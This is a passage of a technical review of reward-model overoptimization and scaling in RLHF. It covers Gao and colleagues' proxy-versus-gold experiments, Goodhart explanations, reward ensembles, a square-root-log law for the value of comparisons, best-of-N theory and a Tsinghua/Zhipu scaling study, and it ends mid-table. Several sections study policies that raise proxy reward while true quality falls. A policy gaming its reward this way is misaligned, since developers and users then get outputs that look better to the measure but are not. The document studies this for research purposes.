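Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whether the loss came from a larger model or from more labels. They compared each proxy's loss with the gold reward of the response it scored highest out of 1,000, and found what they called weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer can use a larger model or more labels, whichever is cheaper, and track progress by the held-out loss.

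### A larger policy gained less

The policy comparison used a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and remained better overall, but its gold reward rose less from start to peak. The pattern was similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

The team had expected the larger policy to gain less, since it started from a higher level. They were more surprised that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner and so peak at a smaller KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had the lower KL divergence.

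Gao and colleagues suggested an explanation based on Bayesian inference, which they offered only as a hypothesis. RLHF reweights the starting policy by the reward, much as Bayes' rule reweights a prior belief by new evidence. On this view, a larger SFT model is a better prior because it imitates the human-written examples more accurately. The reward model provides the same evidence, with the same faults, for both policies.

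Bai and colleagues had found roughly parallel lines for policies of different sizes, which would mean that the same increase in d brings equal gains. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Bai and colleagues plotted the score of the reward model used in training, while Gao and colleagues measured gains with a separate gold model. Bai's formula for small adjustments also allows a larger policy to gain less at the same KL if its responses are more uniformly good, but neither team tested this.

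Two policies, one five times the size of the other and both from the GPT-3 generation, are weak evidence for a general rule. The larger policy's smaller gain is plausible for other reasons, but the finding that both policies peaked at the same point is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports an experiment in which larger policies began to decline sooner.

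### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted the two coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways this can happen.

The simplest case is random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both with a mean of zero and a normal distribution. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score x̂ is then

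$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true quality, half of any apparent gain is real. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. The team therefore used this kind of error to explain why α is lower than the slope of the proxy's own score, but it could not explain why the gold reward peaks and then declines.

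They attributed most of the decline, and hence β, to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. A preference for length, like the one in the summarization study, can cause this. Longer answers may always be better within the training data, but optimization produces far longer answers, for which extra length is no longer always an improvement. On this account, β falls with proxy size because larger proxies score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

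Later work supports the idea that unfamiliar responses are a large part of the problem. The reward model learns from the SFT model's responses but has to judge those of a policy that keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly adjusts the reward model to suit the current policy, without any new labels. Policies trained this way reached a higher final reward than those trained with standard PPO, whose gains stalled early. This improvement without new labels suggests that a lack of labels was not the only problem.

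However, random error can do more damage than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 theoretical paper, examined errors with heavy tails, where huge overestimates are more common. It found that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a KL penalty.

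α and β therefore separate the effects only approximately. A reader of the team's post on the forum LessWrong doubted that the effects could separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that part of the random error does separate cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry". The conference version of the paper keeps the explanation of α but drops the one for β.

### Fresh labels, penalties and noise

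If unfamiliar responses cause the decline, new labels on the current policy's responses should delay it. Gao and colleagues worked out how much their RL curve would imply. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model at the start of each. Every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together give

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

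Retraining thus adds βd log k. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, four stages would raise the gold reward at d = 4.48 from 1.8 to about 4.3, which is almost certainly too optimistic. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. It also implies unlimited gains as the stages become shorter, because it relies on the formula near zero, where the formula is wrong. The team did not test the calculation by retraining.

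A KL penalty, the more common defence, did not improve the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL. It made the policy stop changing sooner, so it affected the gold reward much as ending training early would. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the team left it out of the other runs. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they had left at their defaults.

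Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The gold reward again rose and then fell, so the pattern does not depend on OpenAI's models or on noiseless labels. With noisy labels and a single reward model, a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also reduced performance considerably.

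Coste and colleagues did better with five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, so a response that only one model scored too highly gained little. Combined with a KL penalty one twentieth as strong, either rule prevented the decline with no notable loss of performance. In best-of-N sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, using five models improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These gains came on top of those from larger proxies and more data. Using several reward models can therefore remove some of the limit that a reward model places on a policy, without collecting more comparisons.

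## How the best attainable reward grows with the number of comparisons

The formula that Aouad and colleagues proposed in September 2026 for the value of additional comparisons describes only the peak of the gold reward curve, the highest gold reward that a policy can reach with a given dataset. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, in nats, the gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

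$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so more comparisons help little if the policy has to stay close to its starting point, and letting it move further helps little when there are few comparisons. M affects the limit only through the square root of its logarithm, so the returns to labelling diminish very quickly.

### Choosing among responses with random rewards

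The law comes from a simplified model in which each of a large set of possible responses has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The developer picks M pairs and gets a label for each showing which response has the higher reward. The theorem doesn't cover adaptive choice, in which earlier labels influence later pairs. Each response is then available to the policy with probability p, and the policy must choose one of the available responses, which it can use the labels to do.

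The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The informed policy earns Δ more than this. Two separate arguments give upper bounds on Δ.

The first concerns K. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so very high rewards are rare. The new policy can make them more common, but the KL divergence limits how much more. A standard inequality from information theory gives, for every positive number t,

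$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Since this holds for every t, the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

This is the square-root relation that Bai and colleagues observed, with a perfect correlation between the reward and the change in the policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves the same ceiling for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Whatever the training algorithm, raising this ceiling requires a starting policy that produces outstanding responses more often than a normal distribution would allow.

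The second argument is based on the number of different responses in the data, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of the others stays at μ. The policy can therefore improve on μ only by choosing a response that appears in the data, and it cannot do better than the best one available. On average, at most 2pM of the responses in the data are available.

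The best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. It averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. In general, the average for n draws is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations. Allowing for cases in which no labelled response is available, or none is better than average, gives

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

The second argument holds for any kind of label, even an exact score for every response labellers see. In this model, then, the number of responses people have looked at limits the gain, and more precise judgements of the same responses cannot raise that limit.

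### How close a policy can get to the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues constructed a policy that nearly reaches the law's upper bound on reward. The developer ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. The policy randomly draws about e^K of the available ranked responses, if there are that many, and picks the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-N sampling with N chosen to fit the KL budget.

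When p is 1, M is large and K is not a constraint, the policy's gain is about σ√(2 log √(2M)). Taking the square root of 2M halves its logarithm, so the gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of √2. The theory therefore gives the shape of the curve, but its height is uncertain by about 40%.

The theorem also covers noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the developer ranks each response by its share of wins. The proof bounds the reward lost through ranking mistakes, but this bound approaches zero only when the dataset is extremely large. If the standard deviation of the rewards equals the scale of the noise, the bound for 774 responses is about 30,000 standard deviations, which is too large to be useful. For datasets too small for the main argument, the proof uses a policy that follows the label of one randomly chosen pair, whose gain does not increase with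 M. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the law holds for noisy labels at practical dataset sizes.

### What another comparison is worth

The law's implications are easiest to see if we assume that the gain is proportional to √log M, with no constant added, and that p is 1.

| Comparisons | log M | √log M | Gain relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 | 1.00 |
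| 4,800 | 8.48 | 2.91 | 1.15 |
| 38,400 | 10.56 | 3.25 | 1.28 |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 | 1.40 |
| 600,000 | 13.30 | 3.65 | 1.44 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by 40%. Doubling the number again to 600,000 adds under 3%, and raising the gain 10% above its level at 300,000 would take about 4.2 million comparisons. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. The gain never stops growing, but it grows so slowly that a developer who is paying for labels may have to treat it as if it had stopped.

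These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that no constant is added. Aouad and colleagues fitted the gain as a + b√log M, with a constant a and a slope b. If a reward model trained on 600 comparisons produced no gain, doubling 300,000 comparisons would add about 9% to the gain. The law gives the relative sizes of successive gains, but a developer has to measure the gain at two or more points to learn their absolute sizes.

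### An experiment with 300,000 synthetic labels

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 English prompts, about a third of them on coding, from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, generated 600 responses to each prompt. The team split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, which the gold model labelled.

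For each setting, the team trained ten proxies on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It then applied best-of-N sampling, with N up to 8,192, to 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

They also tried exponential tilting, which takes the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, the same formula DPO is derived from, and applies it to the fixed pool of 8,192 responses. This simulates what reinforcement learning would achieve if it worked perfectly. In the settings with noisy labels, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

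Four curves competed to describe the results. Each had two adjustable constants, and R² gives the share of the variation that each explained:

| Proxy (parameters) | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
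| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, but it distinguishes √log M from log M much less clearly. With the 0.6-billion proxy, the two fit about equally well, and log M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels and the two larger proxies, √log M predicted the results significantly better.

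The near-tie is unsurprising, because the two curves hardly differ over this range. If they start and end at the same points, the largest gap between them is about 4% of the total rise. Their predictions differ more for larger datasets. If the gain were proportional to log M, with no constant added, it would nearly double from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and doubling the data again would add 5.5%, compared with 2.7% under the other curve.

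The choice between √log M and log M also depends on the tails of the reward distribution. For normally distributed rewards, the best of n draws grows with √(2 log n). If high rewards were more common, as in an exponential distribution, it would grow with log n. The team looked at the gold scores for four of the test prompts. None of the four distributions was quite normal, and all had their longer tail on the low side, so exceptionally good responses were no more common than in a normal distribution. That small sample slightly favours √log M over log M.

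The results for the smallest proxy also differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who saw almost no benefit from the first 2,000 comparisons. If the new curve had been flat up to 2,000 comparisons and straight afterwards, a fit to √log M on ten evenly spaced points would have had an R² of about 0.96, but Aouad and colleagues found 0.992 with noiseless labels. The threshold may therefore be specific to the older GPT-3 models or their training settings. The fits for the 4-billion proxy and for noisy labels are too loose to rule out a threshold.

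### Where the experiment and the theory part

The experiment supports the formula more than it supports the explanation behind it. In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so a reward model that worked this way would have gained nothing on them. It would have gained little even on the training prompts, because each response was in only one pair. All the winners would look equally good, and their expected reward would be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, however many pairs the developer collected.

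The actual reward models must have learned what good responses have in common and applied it to new prompts, which the theory doesn't account for. Aouad and colleagues fairly describe their selection problem as an analogy for reward optimization, so extending the law beyond the range they tested is risky. The derivation doesn't explain why generalization to new prompts should follow the same curve.

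The experiment also increased the number of prompts in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the dataset of 600 covered two prompts and the dataset of 300,000 covered 1,000. A developer who collected 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would presumably do much worse than the formula predicts, while one who spread 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might do better. The formula could equally well describe the returns to prompts, because log M equals 5.7 plus the logarithm of the number of prompts.

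Larger datasets also meant more training. The proxies trained for one pass over the data, in batches of 600 comparisons and at a constant learning rate, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Some of the improvement among the smaller datasets may have come from the additional updates, although extra passes over the same data barely improved the reward models of Gao and colleagues.

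The limit of 8,192 samples could also have lowered the measured peaks. If any proxy's gold reward was still rising at that limit, the experiment underestimated its peak. The limit corresponds to a K of 8.0 nats, while log M reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset. The best reward can keep rising after log M passes 8.0, at about 3,000 comparisons, even though √min(log M, K) stops rising there, because the formula leaves out constants. For the constructed policy, the quantity to compare with K is log √(2M), which stays below 8.0 throughout and is only 6.7 at 300,000 comparisons.

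Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Tilting only reweights responses that the starting policy produced, so it leaves out the unfamiliar responses that a policy can learn to produce under PPO, where the reward model's errors may be worst. The labels also came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

### How far to optimize on a given dataset

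If the law is right, a developer should choose K to match the dataset. Below log M, the policy leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and above it, further optimization brings no gain. The uncertain constants make the matching point a wide range. The lower figures below come from the constructed policy and the upper ones from the ceiling, both with p equal to 1:

| Comparisons | Matching K (nats) | Equivalent N in best-of-N |
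|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.5 to 7.1 | 93 to 3,300 |
| 4,800 | 4.6 to 9.2 | 265 to 26,000 |
| 38,400 | 5.6 to 11.2 | 750 to 210,000 |
| 300,000 | 6.7 to 13.3 | 2,100 to 1.6 million |

The absolute numbers are too loose to use as a stopping rule. They are also too optimistic for small datasets, since the same calculation would match best-of-16 to about 20 comparisons, far too few to train a useful reward model. The rate of change is more informative. Ten times as many comparisons justify 1.2 to 2.3 more nats, or 3 to 10 times as many samples per prompt. A developer who collects more labels but keeps using the same small N may therefore see little benefit.

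These figures do not apply to PPO, which needs far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain. The bound σ√(2K) assumes that all KL divergence goes towards higher reward, but, as Gao and colleagues noted, a policy can also change in ways that improve neither the proxy nor the gold score. A PPO run at 13 nats may therefore still be well below the best reward attainable with 300,000 comparisons.

The law also predicts a plateau beyond the matching point, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a decline, because the reward models differ. The theoretical model gives every response its expected reward given the labels, so a response that does not appear in the comparisons gets the average reward. Optimizing harder against this model neither raises nor lowers the true reward. A trained reward model may overrate unfamiliar responses, so optimizing harder against it can lower the true reward.

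*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines a much more extreme version of this problem: a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed proxy reward in a complex environment. It measures how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. A dataset of M yes-or-no labels on pairs chosen in advance can supply at most M bits. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with too little information does worse than one that acts with no information, but limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The conclusion rests on strong assumptions about how rare good outcomes are, but it agrees with the simpler theory that the right amount of optimization depends on how much the developer has communicated about the true reward.

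*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a more practical analysis, based on the reward model's errors instead of the number of labels. Let ε be the share of pairs of the starting policy's responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as probable as it was under the starting policy, so mistakes that affect a share ε of those pairs can affect at most a share Nε after selection. The other source of loss is failing to find good responses that the starting policy rarely produces, and this loss shrinks as N grows.

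If the second loss falls as C/N, where C depends on how rare the good responses are, the total is roughly

$$N\varepsilon + \frac{C}{N}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, and it is smallest at N = √(C/ε). The reward model has to make a quarter as many mistakes before it is worth drawing twice as many samples. If ε fell as a power of the number of comparisons, the best log N would rise in proportion to log M, as Aouad and colleagues' law also implies. On human labels, however, Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by only about one point. A fall in the error rate from 28% to 27% would raise the best N by about 2%. That comparison is probably too pessimistic, because much of the measured error is disagreement among labellers and not a fault in the reward model.

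The guarantee must also hold in the worst case, where all the reward model's mistakes fall on the responses with the highest scores. When a reward model misorders a quarter of pairs, Nε reaches 1 at N = 4 and the bound no longer guarantees anything, although best-of-N often keeps improving well beyond that point.

For developers who cannot locate the best N, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from a fixed top share by score, such as the best 1%, instead of the highest-scoring response. They prove that their bound on the loss then no longer grows with the number of samples, because additional samples only locate that share more precisely. The developer still has to choose the size of the share, which sets how strongly the method optimizes. A more accurate reward model justifies a smaller share.

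## Tsinghua and Zhipu's test of responses, prompts and policy size

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained no policy, so their formula doesn't show how much of the attainable reward reinforcement learning achieves. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had tested this directly in December 2024. They trained more than 20 models from Zhipu's GLM series, with policies and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, and concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. Later work mostly conflicts with their result on policy size, though much of it uses a different kind of reward.

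### Preferences and right answers in one reward model

The reward model learned from two kinds of label. About 40% of its data was open chat, with labels showing which response was preferred to another, and training on this data used the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Mathematics and programming made up about 30% each, with each response labelled correct or incorrect, and the reward model learned to estimate the probability that a response was correct. The study therefore covers both human preferences and correctness, but most of its test results concern correctness.

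During policy training, the policy generated M responses to each prompt, with M between 1 and 16. The team then rescaled the reward model's scores within each prompt:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_M)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_M)}$$

The policy thus learns which of its responses to a prompt were better than the others, however hard the prompt was. Each update used the responses to 128 prompts, whatever the value of M. GRPO was less stable than PPO, so the team also multiplied negative rewards by a constant below one in the GRPO runs.

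### From 1 to 16 responses per prompt

Most runs started from a 9-billion-parameter SFT model. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, before and after PPO. The benchmarks test competition math (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), contest programming (LiveCodeBench), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and general knowledge in multiple-choice form (MMLU).

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
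|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

Going from 4 responses to 16 raised the average by 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and by 0.1 with the larger one. Without MMLU, the gains are 0.9 and 0.4 points, still small for four times the sampling. The largest improvements came between one response and four, and Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight.

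The table has no margins of error. A score near 50% on a test of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a one-point difference on a single benchmark could easily be chance. With a single response, the score equals the mean and the rescaled reward is undefined, so the team must have handled those runs differently, which could account for some of the gain from one response to four.

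The plateau did not depend on the algorithm. With GRPO, the average rose from 52.0 to 53.1 under the 9-billion-parameter reward model and from 53.6 to 53.9 under the 32-billion-parameter one. GRPO moved the policy further from the SFT model and lengthened its responses more.

Best-of-N sampling with the same reward models improved results on the four reasoning benchmarks considerably more than PPO did. The reward models could therefore select better answers than the policy learned to give. Some gap is unavoidable because best-of-N samples N answers to each test question, while the trained policy gives only one.

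### Later runs with hundreds of responses

A month later Zhenyu Hou, the study's first author, reported much better results from sampling more responses per prompt. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on long solutions that include mistakes and corrections, then applied reinforcement learning with 64 responses per prompt. Sampling 64 responses raised a 14-billion-parameter policy's GPQA score by about 6 points, while sampling four raised it by about 3. They also sampled more randomly, loosened the KL constraint and rewarded varied wording, so the number of responses was one of several changes. But when they varied that number for the 14-billion-parameter policy, accuracy kept improving up to 64.

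Other researchers have sampled more responses per prompt on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. Its mathematics scores fell when they kept using 16 responses, but rose again with 512.

Sampling so many responses might help on problems the policy rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts include a correct solution in about 15% of cases, and 512 attempts do in over 99%. When no attempt is correct, an exact right-or-wrong reward gives the policy nothing to imitate. If the policy solves a problem half the time, four attempts already include both a right and a wrong answer in seven cases out of eight, so extra attempts add much less.

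In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared settings with the same compute budget, measured as the total number of responses generated. Generating few responses per problem brought quick gains that soon levelled off, while larger numbers did better as the budget grew. In runs with 32 problems per batch, they tried up to 2,048 responses per problem, but 512 remained the best choice at high budgets. On hard problems, the best number stopped growing sooner.

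Hou and colleagues' runs with 16 responses used four times the computation of their runs with four, so their plateau did not come from spreading a fixed budget too thinly. The more likely causes are the learned reward model, the mix of prompts and the length of training. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that agrees with their result. Going from one response to four halved the number of rounds a Llama model needed to master its training questions, from about 200 to about 100, but did not raise its accuracy on new questions.

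### Where the larger reward model did not help

On reasoning benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter reward model led to better policies than the 9-billion one whenever the policy sampled more than two responses per prompt. In the table above, the larger reward model raises the average by 1.2 points at four responses and 0.6 at sixteen.

The result was the opposite on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of open-ended requests, from which the team had removed the mathematics and reasoning questions. Policies trained with the 9-billion-parameter reward model did clearly better there, and scores dropped significantly at 16 responses per prompt. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted the noise in the preference data. This would fit the difference between tasks, since correct-or-incorrect labels are usually much less noisy than preferences. They did not test the explanation,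 for instance by training on cleaner preferences.

A later comparison found no such reversal in chat. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and it scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, with the largest one. With the smallest, it mainly learned to write longer responses. The AlignBench result may therefore reflect Zhipu's preference data more than a general disadvantage of large reward models.

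MMLU scores depend mostly on what a model learned in pretraining. With the larger reward model and 16 responses, PPO lowered the score from 71.4 to 69.4 but GRPO left it at 71.4, so the size of the reward model cannot be the whole cause of the drop under PPO.

### An early plateau in benchmark scores

To see whether more prompts would help, Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for policy training and tested the policy as it trained on them. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then barely improved.

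At 128 prompts per update, 200,000 prompts give about 1,560 updates. The number of prompts and updates rose together, so the experiment cannot show how many different prompts the early gains required. It does show that increasing both further brought little improvement in this setup. The published curves average runs with different reward models and numbers of responses, so a setting that kept improving might not be visible in them.

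The rising reward and flat scores suggest that the policy was learning to increase its reward without solving more problems. Part of the rise might reflect better responses, because the reward also covers chat, which the mathematics and programming tests do not measure. Unlike the gold reward in OpenAI's synthetic experiment, the benchmark scores levelled off without a clear decline.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of distinct prompts from that of the number of updates. They trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers and varied how often each problem appeared, while keeping the total number shown, counting repeats, constant. Showing a smaller set up to 25 times worked about as well as showing each problem once, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. At least for this kind of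 training, the number of updates mattered much more than the number of distinct problems.

The plateau also occurs with exact rewards, as it did for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that stalled after 3,000 steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens towards a ceiling. An imperfect reward model can cause earlier flattening or lower the ceiling, but some flattening seems normal in this kind of reinforcement learning.

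ByteDance's *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a case in which adding newly collected prompts lowered performance. In the Tsinghua and Zhipu study, the 200,000 prompts had no preference labels, and gains continued in the experiment that added labelled data for the reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, nevertheless cites the study as evidence that even much more preference data brings little improvement.

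### More questions or more solutions for the reward model

That experiment used 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series, Hou and colleagues kept every question and varied the number of labelled solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they fixed the number of solutions at 40 and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. Some datasets in the two series have the same size:

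| Labelled solutions | More questions | More solutions per question |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 11,000 questions × 5 | 1,375 questions × 40 |
| 110,000 | 11,000 questions × 10 | 2,750 questions × 40 |
| 220,000 | 11,000 questions × 20 | 5,500 questions × 40 |

The team tested each reward model on 500 MATH problems by having it choose among 4 or 64 answers that a 9-billion-parameter chat model gave to each problem. When datasets were the same size, those with more questions always produced the better reward model, and the gap was wider with 64 answers. With 40 solutions per question, performance improved almost linearly as the number of questions grew. Adding more solutions to the same questions also helped, but less.

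This is the clearest evidence so far that variety matters more than volume, because the number of labels stays the same. It also supports the suspicion that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias's formula overestimates the return to more comparisons on the same prompts.

The effort needed to gain this advantage depends on the task. A computer can easily generate and check forty solutions to a mathematics question once someone has supplied the answer, so the extra solutions may still be worthwhile for a developer short of questions. When people have to judge every response, extra responses save much less effort, and covering more prompts is usually a better use of their time. However, the experiment covered only one subject, with responses labeled correct or incorrect, and the team did not train policies against these reward models.

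New questions thus helped the reward model but did little for the policy. A labelled question adds information about which answers are right, whereas an unlabelled prompt only lets the policy learn more of what the reward model already contains, including its mistakes. Hou and colleagues therefore advise collecting as many varied prompts as possible for reward models, but only a moderate number of good ones for policies.

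They also tried to get more information from each solution by training process reward models, which score every intermediate step. To label a step, they continued the solution from that point many times and counted how often the final answer was right. The process models chose better answers on MATH than models trained on final answers alone. Results were mixed on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, for which they had no step labels. At 9 billion parameters, the process model was better on LiveCodeBench and worse on GPQA, and at 32 billion the reverse was true. They therefore used only final-answer reward models to train policies.

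### Smaller gains for larger policies

In the best-known result, larger policies gained less from RLHF. Hou and colleagues trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters with the same reward model and training strategy, and measured the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also found that the larger of two policies gained less in their synthetic experiment.

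The percentages are evidently percentage points. In the table of PPO results, the 9-billion-parameter policy's average on those three benchmarks rises from 32.3% before training to 36.8% after it, with four responses per prompt and the 32-billion-parameter reward model. This is a gain of about 4.5 points, or 14% of the starting score.

Weaker models tend to gain more percentage points because they have more errors to correct. Suppose that a small policy improves from 40% to 44.4% and a large one from 75% to 76.9%. The small policy has removed 4.4 of its 60 points of error, or 7.3%, and the large one has removed 1.9 of its 25, or 7.6%. A smaller gain in points therefore need not mean that the large policy learned less.

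The study does not give the starting scores of the larger policies, which determine whether this happened in the real experiment. The 9-billion policy removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion policy gained 1.9 points, so it would have had to start at about 71% to remove the same share. That seems too high for a chat model of 2024. Hou, Lv and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 76.6% on 500 MATH problems and 53.6% on GPQA, so it would have needed about 82% on LiveCodeBench to average 71% across the three benchmarks. If the 200-billion policy started at 50%, it removed only 3.8% of its errors. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference between the policies, but not all of it.

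How the two hypothetical policies compare depends on the measure. Both remove the same share of their errors, but the small policy's log-odds of a right answer rise by 0.18 and the large one's by 0.10. A strong model's remaining errors are also likely to be on harder questions, so removing the same share of them may take more learning.

The gains fell even with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so an undersized reward model probably doesn't explain the decline. Using the same training strategy for every policy could have put the larger ones at a disadvantage. Developers often lower the learning rate for larger models, as Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, did in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025). Using the same reward model may also have favored some policies over others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that different starting policies improve most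 with different reward models, and that the most accurate reward model is not always the best choice.

The rescaling of rewards might also matter. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct and score 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. After rescaling, these become −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, about as large as the rewards for a prompt where half the answers are wrong. A stronger policy answers more prompts correctly every time, so more of its training would be based on meaningless differences between scores. With exact rewards of 0 or 1, four correct answers score the same and produce no update. The team did not test this explanation, but it would explain why larger policies do better in experiments with checkable answers.

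### Larger policies with checkable answers

Most later experiments on policy size use mathematics problems and reward a correct answer directly, without a reward model. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and used the share of wrong answers, L, as their measure. They found that it falls as a power of the training data or compute X:

$$\log L = -k(N)\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

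Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and K_max and N₀ are constants. The exponent k(N) determines the share of errors that additional training removes. If k is 0.1, ten times as much training removes about 21% of the remaining errors at any starting accuracy. The team found that k rises with model size, so larger policies learned more from the same data by this measure, but k hardly grows beyond 32 billion parameters. Formulas fitted to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model well, and the same form fitted Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

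Hou, Lv and colleagues published scores on 500 MATH problems before and after reinforcement learning for three policies, which allow both calculations:

| Policy | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
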